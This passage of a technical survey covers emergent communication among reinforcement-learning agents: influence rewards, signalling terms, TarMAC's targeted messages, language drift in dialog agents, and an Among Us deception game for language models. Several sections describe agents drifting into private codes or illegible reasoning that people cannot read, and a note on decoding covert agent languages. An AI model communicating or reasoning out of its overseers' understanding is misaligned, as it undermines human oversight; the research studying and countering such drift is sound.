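### Rewarding speakers for influence

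Some researchers have turned these measures into training signals. Jaques and colleagues reward an agent for changing what others do, as well as for its own success. Agent $k$'s total reward is $\alpha e^k + \beta c^k$, where $e^k$ is its reward from the task and $c^k$ is its influence on the other agents:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\;\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\big)$$

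The first distribution describes agent $j$'s behaviour given $k$'s actual message and what $j$ sees ($s_t^j$). The second averages that behaviour over the messages $k$ might have sent.

They tested this in two games with five agents that collect apples for themselves. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In *Harvest*, apples grow back more slowly if the agents pick too many. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training:

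| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only, no messages | 89 | 485 |
| Reward for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Reward for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |

The first two rows differ in both the channel and the influence reward, so Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that had a channel but learned to use it from task reward alone. For most of training, these agents did significantly worse than those with the influence reward. In *Cleanup*, the best setting gave the message output no task reward.

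The last row shows that agents could influence each other without a special channel. In one *Cleanup* run, an agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so another agent that couldn't see the apples could tell from the movement that some had appeared.

Agents with the influence reward also sent messages that matched their own actions more consistently. Messages had above-average influence on listeners in fewer than 10% of time steps, so a measure averaged over a whole game could easily miss their influence.

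*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the influence reward rewards an agent for affecting others whether or not anyone benefits. Jaques and colleagues argue that messages are a special case, because the listener learns only from task reward and can ignore any message that doesn't help it. They found that agents that were influenced more also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But the correlations compare runs with different settings, so some runs may have trained better in both respects. Jaques and colleagues also note that their agents meet repeatedly, which lets a listener learn to ignore an unreliable speaker. A listener that meets a speaker only once has no chance to learn this.

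Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, raise a different objection, that training listeners to react immediately may turn messages into commands, when a description they could use later would be more valuable. People take in a great deal of information and rarely act on it at once.

### Helping both sides to start

Neither agent gains by communicating until the other does, and the usual bonus for randomness makes this problem worse by pushing the speaker back towards choosing symbols at random. To address it, Eccles and colleagues added one training term for the speaker and one for the listener.

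The speaker's term encourages it to use all its symbols overall but to choose fairly predictably in any given situation. The program minimises

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda H(\bar\pi_M) + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(H(m_t \mid x_t) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2\big],$$

where $H(\bar\pi_M)$ is the entropy of the speaker's messages across all situations and $H(m_t \mid x_t)$ is their entropy in one situation. The target is usually about half the maximum. Pushing the second entropy all the way to zero would seem more natural, but this led to poor solutions, perhaps because a speaker that has become fully predictable is hard to move to a better code.

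The listener's term rewards it for acting differently from the prediction $\bar\pi$, which ignores messages:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid x_t) - \bar\pi(a \mid x'_t)\big|$$

Neither term specifies what the messages should mean. The listener's term can even hurt performance on the task at first, because most ways of reacting to a meaningless symbol are harmful. Its purpose is to give the speaker a listener that reacts to messages, just as the speaker's term gives the listener something to attend to.

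The researchers tried both terms on two tasks in which the speaker had information that the listener needed. In the first, each agent saw one handwritten digit, and the listener had to give the sum after getting one of 20 symbols from the speaker. Without communication, it could be right only 10% of the time. The second, Treasure Hunt, lasted 500 steps. One agent could find out which of four tunnels held a treasure but couldn't reach it, while the other could reach it but had to search. They could send each other one of five symbols at every step, and each treasure earned both agents a reward of 1. The table covers 50 runs for each setting:

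| Extra training term | Digit sum: runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt: runs with useful communication | Treasure Hunt: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

For Treasure Hunt, a run counted as useful if it scored more than 13, the best result in 50 runs without a channel.

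Eccles and colleagues also tried Jaques and colleagues' influence reward. It failed in all 50 runs of the digit task and did not significantly improve results in Treasure Hunt. They explain that a speaker can influence a responsive listener with symbols that have nothing to do with its own digit. Unlike the signalling term, the influence reward therefore doesn't encourage the speaker to be informative.

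The two terms helped agents find a code, but often not the best one. In a typical Treasure Hunt run, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel and otherwise left its partner to search the other three.

Another approach is to make the speaker's messages encode its observations. In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, adding a channel raised the average reward in the RedBlueDoors task by 0.81 with this method and by 0.55 with Eccles and colleagues' terms. The channel made no clear difference with ordinary reinforcement learning.

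Chauhan and Bera examined the starting problem in their two-arm task by pairing a receiver that had learned to follow the designed code with a speaker that had to learn from scratch. Success rose from 56.2% to 85.7%, so two bits were enough for a learned code. The agents could keep a good code once they had one, but they usually failed to find one. The size of the improvement is less certain, because these agents also inherited trained movements and had twice as much training in total.

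In the drone task, agents trained with Eccles and colleagues' terms succeeded 93.1% of the time, slightly less than the 98.3% for agents trained without them, but communication was easy to learn in that task. Chauhan and Bera did not report testing the terms in the two-arm task, where help with starting to communicate matters most.

### Working out what messages mean

The measures so far show whether messages have an effect, but not what they mean. The simplest way to learn what they mean is to train another network to recover facts from them. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), such a network identified the speaker's situation 58% of the time, against 25% by chance. Chauhan and Bera found that the drone's symbols carried a mixture of the goal's location and the direction the vehicle should steer. A decoder fitted to one pair's code was useless for another pair's, even after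 the researchers matched the symbols as well as they could.

In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) look for readable rules instead. Their program groups messages by a property of the picture, such as whether it contains a circle, and looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups. If the third symbol is always 7 for pictures with a circle and something else for the rest, the program reports that 7 in third place goes with circles. It could miss a property that either of two symbols can express, and the researchers applied it only to a game with one message, where meaning can't depend on earlier turns.

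*GlossoGen* uses a language model to annotate messages in context. The model is given the preceding conversation and a grammar inferred from the group's code, and it labels one message at a time. Others have tried machine translation that learns without matched examples. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reports that this method sometimes invents details, and that large vocabularies and unpredictable messages make it less accurate. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) offers an algorithm for reconstructing hidden information from agents' communications, which might also help to decode covert languages.

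These methods mostly describe what the speaker encodes, and the matrix games show that a listener may use none of it. Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky instead built a listener that turns each message into a prediction, viewable as a picture, of what the listener will see later. In a maze with two corridors, the pictures showed part of the route to the flag instead of singling out the flag. The researchers attributed this to the maze's design, in which only the flag's position changed.

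A more direct test is to change a message and check whether the listener acts on its supposed meaning. In one Treasure Hunt run, when a certain symbol was sent, the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel 75% of the time. When Eccles and colleagues made the channel repeat that symbol, the listener reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average instead of 101. Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the sender's list of codes, and the receiver gave the new code every time, although nobody had translated the numbers that passed between the two agents.

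## Several rounds of messages before each action

In Treasure Hunt, agents could send each other one symbol at every step as they moved. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, let agents exchange messages more than once before each step and tested whether the extra round helped. One of their tasks, the hard version of a traffic junction, runs as follows:

1. The program sends up to 20 cars along fixed routes on a grid of 18 by 18 squares, where two-way roads cross at four junctions.
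2. Each car sees only the block of 3 by 3 squares around it.
3. The cars exchange messages once or twice. Every car can hear every other.
4. Each car then moves forward or brakes.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4. Each collision costs 10 points, and each car loses a little at every step, more the longer it has been on the road.

A run succeeds if no cars collide. Messages can help only by changing when the cars brake, and cars can already avoid many accidents without them by slowing down before junctions.

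### How a car picks out the messages it needs

When 20 cars talk at once, most of the messages are irrelevant to any one of them. An earlier method called CommNet gave every car the average of all the messages. TarMAC instead splits each message into a signature of 16 numbers, which indicates whom the message is for, and a value of 32 numbers, which holds the content. Each receiver also produces a query, 16 numbers that indicate what it is looking for. It then combines the messages in three steps:

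1. It compares its query $q_j$ with each sender's signature $k_i$ by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The sum is large if both have large values in the same places.
2. It converts these scores into weights $\alpha_{ji}$ that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each sender's value $v_i$ by its weight and adds up the results.

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp(q_j^\top k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_j^\top k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji}\, v_i$$

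Here $d_k$ is the length of a signature, and $c_j$ is the blend that receiver $j$ receives. The researchers don't specify what any of the numbers should mean.

Suppose three agents are searching a picture for colours, another of Das and colleagues' tasks. Their signatures have four numbers, the first three of which have come to stand for red, green and blue, and the value is the sender's horizontal position. Agent 3 is looking for blue, so its query is (0, 0, 2, 0).

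| Sender | Standing on | Signature | Value | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | blue | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 20 | 2 | 0.787 |
| Agent 2 | red | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Agent 3 | nothing | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 | 0.107 |

Agent 3 receives a blend of about 17.6, much closer to the blue square at 20 than the plain average of 12.3 would be. If its query had a 4 in place of the 2, agent 1's weight would rise to 0.965 and the blend to 19.6. Agents also receive their own messages, and agents that had reached their goals gave most of the weight to their own.

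### What a second round adds

In a second round, each agent first updates its memory $h_j$ with what it has just heard:

$$h'_j = \tanh\big(W\,[c_j \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

Here $W$ is a set of learned weights, and the bars mean the two lists are joined end to end. The agent uses the new memory to produce a new signature, value and query, and the exchange repeats before any agent acts.

Suppose three cars are driving in a line and the first is about to brake. In the first round, it tells the second car. In the second round, the second car can warn the third that it will have to brake too. With only one round per step, the third car might get the warning a step later, after it has driven into the second.

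The table shows how often runs succeeded, averaged over five training runs. The easy version has one junction and at most five cars.

| Messages | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 74.1% |
| CommNet (plain average) | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| TarMAC, one round | 99.9% | 84.6% |
| TarMAC, two rounds | 99.9% | 97.1% |

A second round of messages made no difference at the easy junction but cut the failure rate at the hard one from 15.4% to 2.9%. More than two rounds brought no further gain.

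Das and colleagues found that cars listened most to others that had just crossed one junction and were approaching the next, but they didn't analyze the two rounds separately, so they don't show what the cars used the second round for. They ruled out the simplest explanation, that a second round helps only by letting the cars send more information. Values of a single number worked almost as well as values of 64 numbers, and a second round helped far more than longer messages. The second round may also help just by giving each car more computation before it acts. The control with self-generated messages described earlier could test this.

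Messages and targeting also mattered less in some other tasks. When four agents all had to find red in a picture of 50 by 50 squares, they succeeded 89.5% of the time with either targeted or averaged messages, and 83.6% of the time with no messages. When the agents had different goals, the success rate was 85.8% with targeted messages, 82.4% with averaged messages and 69.1% with no messages. In simulated houses, where four agents had to find a fireplace and each saw only the view from where it stood, targeted messages raised success from 62.1% to 68.9%. That difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, but the average number of steps also fell from 186.5 to 82.5.

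### Passing messages along a chain

Later rounds have a clearer purpose when agents can hear only their neighbours. In a system for steering warehouse robots, Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, let each robot receive at most 13 messages per round, including its own. Robot A can then inform robot B in one round, and B can pass the information to C in the next. The robots trained with four rounds per move, and the researchers then tested them with one to eight. The table shows how often all the robots reached their goals:

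| Robots | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 0% | 77% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 128 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 192 | 0% | 0% | 74% | 94% | 94% |

More crowded warehouses needed more rounds. But these results exaggerate the need for several rounds, because the robots never trained with fewer than four. A network trained with one round would probably do much better than 0%. Collisions were fewest with four rounds at every crowd size, which suggests the robots had adapted to that number.

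In another test, on maps with random obstacles, the researchers replaced half of the messages with random numbers. Groups of up to 32 robots still succeeded every time, while the success rate for 64 robots fell from 98% to 77%. So the content of the messages mattered mainly when the robots were likely to get in each other's way.

### The cost of more agents and more rounds

In TarMAC, every agent weighs the messages of all $N$ agents, so each round takes $N^2$ comparisons. Two rounds with 20 cars take 800 comparisons per step, and four rounds with 5,000 agents would take 100 million. Vyaltsev and colleagues have each agent weigh at most 13 messages per round, which reduces the 100 million to 260,000. Their system took 0.12 seconds per step with 1,000 robots and 0.65 seconds with 5,000, so its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

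*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes targeted communication as a way to reach any agent while avoiding unnecessary messages. TarMAC achieves only part of this, because its agents still send every message to everyone. The targeting happens when the receivers weigh the messages.

Zhang, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication Protocol*, compared one round of messages with two in five methods, including TarMAC and CommNet. On a small junction with five cars, a second round raised the final success of four methods and made the fifth learn faster. They warn that each added round multiplies bandwidth, delay and energy use, which could rule out the approach for robot swarms.

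They also improved results without adding rounds, by penalising messages whose content was spread over many of their numbers. A message of (9, 0, 0), for example, was penalised less than one of (3, 3, 3). With one round, this raised TarMAC's success from 76% to 96% and CommNet's from 74% to 90%. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one round with such an adjustment beat two rounds without it for three of the five methods, while TarMAC and CommNet still did slightly better with two.

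These gains depend on a weak baseline. TarMAC scored 99.9% with one round in Das and colleagues' own test, which used a junction with the same grid size, number of cars and arrival rate, so the penalty may have made up for poor training in the newer experiments. The penalty also doesn't reduce bandwidth by itself, since agents send as many numbers with it as without it.

### When reward comes only after many actions

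In the photograph game, a receiver that guessed at random still won half the time, so the agents got plenty of rewards to learn from. An agent that has to carry out a long plan may almost never succeed by chance. If it has six possible actions at each step and only one sequence of eight actions works, random play finds that sequence about once in 1.7 million attempts.

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, studied how this affects a discrete code. A speaker sees a goal, such as collecting two yellow blocks, and sends one message of up to 20 symbols. The listener, who doesn't see the goal, has to carry it out on a 5 by 5 grid. This may take many actions, but the game is not multi-round because the speaker sends only one message. Each agent had already learned to do the tasks alone with the goal in view, so together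 they mainly had to develop a code.

The researchers compared several speakers:

| Speaker | One object, 3 colours, collecting only | Up to 3 objects, 8 colours, collecting only | Up to 3 objects, 3 colours, 3 kinds of mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91% | 26% | 5% |
| The same, with less random choices | 92% | 42% | 22% |
| Fixed random code | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Consistent speaker | 100% | 100% | 93% |

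Early in training, the ordinary speaker describes the same goal with a different string almost every time, so the listener can't link any string to a result. A fixed random code removes this problem, and listeners learned it perfectly when they only had to collect objects. The code failed once they also had to paint blocks or carry them to a drop zone. The number of goals alone can't explain the failure, because it rises only from 24 in the middle column to 27 in the last. Bogin and colleagues suggest that listeners could no longer work out a random code once the tasks became more complex.

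Their own speaker represents the goal and each possible message as points in the same space. It builds its message one symbol at a time, choosing the symbol that puts the message's point closest to the goal's. Training moves the message's point towards the goal's after a success and away from it after a failure. Similar goals have nearby points, so the speaker tends to describe them similarly even before any symbol has a useful meaning.

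The consistent speaker's codes were also more regular. In one code, "7 6" meant one yellow block, "2 6" one red block and "7 0" two yellow blocks. In the simplest collecting task, the consistent speaker scored 0.54 and the ordinary speaker 0.20 on a measure that gives 1 if each concept has its own symbol and 0 if there is no link between concepts and symbols.

TarMAC avoids most of these difficulties. Its agents don't draw their messages at random, so the same memory always produces the same message until the weights change. All the agents share one set of weights, and corrections pass back through the channel as in DIAL. Rewards are also frequent. In the colour search, the team's reward at every step is the share of its members standing on their goals, and in the houses the agents earn rewards for getting closer to their target. TarMAC's results therefore don't show that agents could learn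 to exchange several rounds of discrete messages when rewards are rare.

### Sharing credit between talking and moving

When a team scores well, the reward doesn't show whether the agents talked well or moved well. TarMAC handles this with a critic, an extra network that estimates future reward during training. It sees the memories and actions of all the agents, and each agent adjusts its weights according to

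$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\; \hat Q(h_1, \dots, h_N, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big],$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. The formula gives credit only to actions. A message gets its correction through the channel, according to how it changed the receivers' actions. After training, the agents no longer need the critic and act on their own observations and the messages they receive.

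Discrete messages trained by REINFORCE lack this correction, so a meaningless symbol sent alongside an excellent move gets the same credit as the move.

*Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2018) avoids the problem another way. It uses smoothed symbols and a simulated world with differentiable physics, so corrections can pass from a final position back through every movement and symbol that led to it. This works only if researchers can write the world's rules in differentiable form.

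### Talking by moving

In Mordatch and Abbeel's world, agents could move and direct their gaze as well as send symbols, and each had a private goal that might require another agent to go somewhere. Agents usually sent the symbol for "go" first, because the listener could then set off before it heard the destination. When agents couldn't send symbols, point or guide, they resorted to pushing.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses the term "implicit signal" for information that others get from an agent's physical position, whether or not the agent intends to convey it. Such signals complicate the usual comparison between agents with and without a communication channel. If agents without a channel still inform each other by moving, the comparison measures only what the channel adds, which may be less than the total effect of communication.

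Movement can be easier to learn from than symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that actions already have consequences in the world, and ask whether gestures could be a stepping stone to language. But an action that also serves as a signal may serve its original purpose less well. According to *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that communicate through their actions often do worse than agents with a separate channel, partly because they can't easily tell a signal from ordinary behaviour. *Learning to Communicate Implicitly By Actions* (2018) stresses that the partner also has to learn to interpret actions, so making them more informative isn't enough.

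Agents give up less when they signal with actions that hardly change the world. In Hanabi, a player's choice of hint can carry a message beyond the hint itself. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* gives agents a shared code that links such choices to messages. One version builds on a known puzzle about hats. Suppose player A sees that B's number is 2 and C's is 4. A adds them, divides by 5 and sends the remainder, 1. B sees C's 4 and works out that its own number must be 2. C finds its number the same way, so one signal informs both. Agents with a shared code averaged 24.91 out of 25 points, while the best learning algorithm in the comparison averaged 23.81.

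Some agents have reason to hide information. In a chase game, the prey gains by keeping its position secret because it earns points until the first predator reaches it. TarMAC's weights never fall exactly to zero, so every agent receives a little of every message. Das and colleagues therefore combined it with IC3Net, a method that lets each agent decide whether to send anything. With ten predators, agents took an average of 52.4 steps to finish with IC3Net alone, 41.7 with targeting added and 35.6 with a second round of messages.

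### Learned messages or designed ones

Instead of letting agents invent a code, designers can build in what the agents communicate about. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares the two approaches in a game where two agents have to occupy two different goals on a grid within 200 steps. Each agent sees only two squares in every direction. In the learned version, an agent sends one bit per step, and reward alone determines its meaning. In the designed version, each agent simulates its next three moves with a small learned model of the world, and another network compresses this plan into eight symbols, each with eight possible values. The agents still have to learn what the symbols mean.

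| Grid | No messages | Learned bit | Message built from a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap is very large, but the two versions differ in capacity as well as in where the message comes from. A plan message can carry 24 bits, while the learned code can carry only one. Widening the learned channel didn't help, though. With two or more symbols per step, or five or more values for a single symbol, the agents stayed below 1% success. More capacity gave them more codes to search through with the same weak reward.

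On the smaller grid, agents could win without messages. Each agent could follow a fixed loop through all 100 squares and stop at the first goal it found. If both stopped at the same goal, the second agent could continue along the loop. This rule would win every game within the time limit, so the silent agents must have scored 0% because they failed to learn. Some of the plan version's advantage may therefore come from easier training in general. In a smaller test, fixing the learned bit at 0 lowered success only from 31.9% to 30.3%.

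Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a small human language instead. For each task, the researchers wrote a program that describes what an agent sees in a few words, such as "Prey North". The agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions from examples while they learned the task by reward. In five tasks, including hunting prey and gathering resources, these agents did better than agents with three kinds of learned continuous messages. They sent 1.19 words per message on average, while the others sent two or four decimal numbers. In one task, where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour, agents using the simplest learned code did almost as well.

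Agents that learned the language but never communicated hunted better than silent agents that hadn't learned it. Learning to describe the scene apparently taught them which features mattered. Part of language's advantage over learned codes therefore comes from this extra teaching, which the agents with the simplest learned code didn't receive.

Designed messages seem to do best when reward is rare and the designer knows what a partner needs to hear. Toquebiau and colleagues' agents did worse when they sent each other their raw observations than when they sent short descriptions. Learned messages do well when training gives frequent and precise corrections. Vyaltsev and colleagues didn't specify what their robots should say, but trained them on about 750 million examples, each pairing what a robot saw with the move a central planner chose. The robots' errors in predicting those moves could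 then shape the messages. Their system beat rivals that mostly share observations in a single round, though the systems also differed in size and training data.

A designed language also helps when agents work with unfamiliar partners. Toquebiau and colleagues assembled hunting teams from agents that had trained in different groups. Teams with learned codes did clearly worse as they became more mixed, while teams with the taught language declined only moderately and stayed ahead. People could also speak to these agents directly. When the researchers inserted the word for "north" by hand, the agents became more likely to move north, although "west" had a weaker effect because they already tended to go that way. However, someone has to write new rules for each task and decide in advance what is worth mentioning.

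## Language models trained to talk in group games

Toquebiau and colleagues had to write a small language for each task. Agents built on a language model already know a human language, so they don't have to invent a code before they can cooperate. But they can win without keeping to the ordinary meanings of words, and agents that train together can come to use English in ways that nobody else understands.

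### Ten rounds about a hidden photograph

Das and Kottur (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to discuss a photograph in English. The answerer sees the photograph and a caption, while the questioner sees only the caption. After ten questions and answers, the questioner has to find the photograph in a large collection. (In a smaller version with meaningless symbols, the agents invented their own code, as in Task & Talk.)

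The agents first learned separately, by imitating conversations in which one person asked another about a picture, and then practised together for reward. Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, rebuilt the game and describe how training moved gradually from imitation to reward. At first the agents imitated people for nine rounds of each conversation and learned from reward only in the tenth. Reward then spread to more rounds until it covered the whole conversation.

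After each round, the questioner predicts the list of numbers that an image-recognition network would compute from the hidden photograph. If $y_t$ is its prediction after round $t$, $y^*$ is the true list and $\ell$ is the distance between two lists, both agents get

$$r_t = \ell(y_{t-1}, y^*) - \ell(y_t, y^*).$$

If an answer reduces the distance from 10 to 7, the agents get a reward of 3. If the next answer is misleading and the distance rises to 8, they lose 1. This makes credit assignment easier than in Task & Talk, where all four messages shared one reward.

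Reward training improved the pair's guesses. In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), the right photograph ranked about 1,000th out of roughly 10,000 after imitation alone and about 500th after reward training. The agents may not have needed ten rounds, however. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, reward-trained pairs guessed no better after the tenth round than after the first, perhaps because the questioner's network forgot earlier answers. Pairs trained only by imitation guessed worse as they talked, because neither agent had practised with the other's phrasing.

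### The answerer with human partners

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the answerer with people. A person asked nine questions about a hidden photograph and then clicked on pictures until they found it. The researchers collected 280 games with each version of the answerer and also ran the game with computer questioners. The table shows the average number of guesses needed, so lower is better:

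| Questioner | Answerer trained by imitation | Answerer also trained by reward |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Agent trained by imitation | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Agent also trained by reward | 4.7 | 4.7 |

People did no better with the reward-trained answerer than with the other version, and rated the two about equally for accuracy and fluency. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that progress made between two AI agents may not carry over to teams that include people.

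The table also suggests a simpler explanation. Changing the answerer made little difference to the computer questioners either, and nearly all of the improvement came from the questioner, which people replaced. Das and Kottur report that their questioner learned to ask about things the answerer was good at, and a person can't get that skill from a better answerer. A fairer test of the reward training would have people answer the trained questioner.

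### How English drifts

Pairs that practised for too long stopped making sense to people, which researchers call language drift. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, the questioner asks "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?" and the answerer replies "you couldn't be late teens, his".

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of language drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as in "it is camping camping". In semantic drift, words change meaning, as when one agent used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is correct English, but the trained partner interprets it differently than a person would.

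They measured the damage in a one-message game, where a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes and a listener picks it out. Most speakers began as captioning models trained on human descriptions. The table shows how often the listener chose correctly on the harder pairs, where guessing succeeds half the time:

| Speaker's training | With its training partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
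| Reward only, with no English | 98% | 50% |
| Captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drifting | 79% | 69% |
| Captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
| Reward used only to choose among ready-made captions | 83% | 86% |

In the third row, training with reward made the speaker better at communicating with its partner but much worse at communicating with people, who understood it less often than they understood a captioning model that had never played the game.

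The penalty in the fourth row is now common in training language models. The program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's current word probabilities and $\pi_0$ gives those it had before reward training. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the model closer to its original English but leaves it less freedom to improve.

In the last row, a frozen captioning model produces 20 candidate sentences, and reward trains only a small network that picks one. Because the captioning model doesn't change, this training can't degrade the speaker's grammar.

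Pragmatic drift can occur even when the speaker chooses only among captions that people wrote for the target, as Lazaridou and colleagues found. When reward trained only the choice of caption, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward also adjusted how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a check on grammar or accuracy would not have caught the problem. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the partner picked the right one, so the partner must have learned something from the sentence beyond its literal meaning.

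### Keeping the original language

One remedy is to keep teaching the agents ordinary language while they play. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) tested this with two translator agents. The first turns French into English, the second turns that English into German, and the reward depends only on the German. The researchers scored both the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

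Before the game, the English scored 29.4 and the final German 15.7. Training only for the game raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2. The English-writing agent began repeating words and making up new ones, such as "cfighting". Freezing that agent protected the English, but the German score rose by only 5.3 points.

When the agents also trained on human translations, a small weight on that training let the German improve by 11.8 points but did not stop the English from drifting. A large weight stopped the drift, but the German score was several points lower.

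Lu and colleagues' own method, seeded iterated learning, repeats a short cycle:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the game for a limited time, so that it improves but drifts a little.
3. Have the teacher translate many sentences.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations, again for a limited time.
5. Let the agent that reads the English adjust to the student.

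As with the replacement of agents in Task & Talk, limited learning time favours regular patterns over idiosyncratic ones, but here each student starts from the previous one and so already knows English. The German score rose by 12.6 points and the English score held steady. When the researchers stopped the cycle partway and returned to ordinary training, the English quickly got worse, so the method limits drift only while it is running.

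The agents still made mistakes with rare words, and the test used single messages, so no reply could build on an earlier misuse. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) later combined the cycle with training on human examples, because that training could collapse in its late stages and the cycle alone made agents worse at predicting human text.

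Agarwal and colleagues tried giving agents several partners, on the theory that a private language is less useful to someone who talks to many people. They trained one questioner with three answerers, and three questioners with one answerer. Sixty-one people then ranked the conversations from 1 (best) to 4:

| Training | Question grammar | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.16 | 2.09 |
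| Reward, one pair | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Reward, one questioner and three answerers | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Reward, three questioners and one answerer | 1.91 | 1.84 |

Extra partners restored the quality of the English without making the guesses worse. Each member of a group of three got only about a third of the reward training, which may partly explain the improvement because it left less time to drift. Shorter training can't be the whole explanation, since the lone questioner in the third row trained as much as the one in the second row and still asked much better questions. A group can still drift together, because a code shared by several agents, as in Graesser and colleagues' communities, doesn't have to resemble English.

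Language drift persists in larger models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models' writing is increasingly odd and sometimes illegible. Training that rewards only a correct final answer does not constrain the reasoning text before it, so that text can drift even when the model has no partner.

### A game of Among Us

In a social deduction game, a group has to work out which of its members is secretly an opponent. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) uses one based on the video game *Among Us*. In the paper's standard version, four crewmates and one imposter move around four rooms, and each player sees only what happens in the room they are in.

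- Each crewmate has four tasks to complete. While working on one, it can't see anything, including a murder in the same room.
- The imposter can kill a crewmate in its room but then has to wait before killing again.
- A player who finds a body can report it, which starts a discussion. Every living player speaks twice, in at most 20 tokens each time.
- The players then vote, and whoever gets the most votes is out of the game.

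The crewmates win if they finish all the tasks or vote out the imposter. The imposter wins if only one crewmate is left. Crewmates get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus small rewards for completing tasks.

Each player is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model. It reads its observations as text and picks its moves from a list. The researchers chose RWKV because one player's record of a game can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and RWKV needs less computation than most language models to process text that long.

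The final result is a poor measure of how useful any one remark was. A crewmate can vote correctly and lose because the others voted differently, or accuse the wrong player and still win.

### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

To give the crewmates more to learn from, Sarkar and colleagues have the program ask each of them, before the discussion and after every message, whom it would vote for. The answers don't affect the game. Because the program knows who the imposter is, it can train each crewmate to give that player, $q$, a higher probability:

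$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t)$$

Here $\tau_t$ is everything the crewmate has seen, done and heard so far. The loss is 1.61 if the crewmate gives the imposter a probability of 20%, and 0.11 if it gives 90%. This is supervised learning with a known right answer, so it works even if the other players say nothing useful.

The same answers provide a reward for speaking. Let $B_t$ be the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give to the true imposter. A crewmate that has just spoken gets the change in that sum:

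$$r^s_t = B_t - B_{t'}$$

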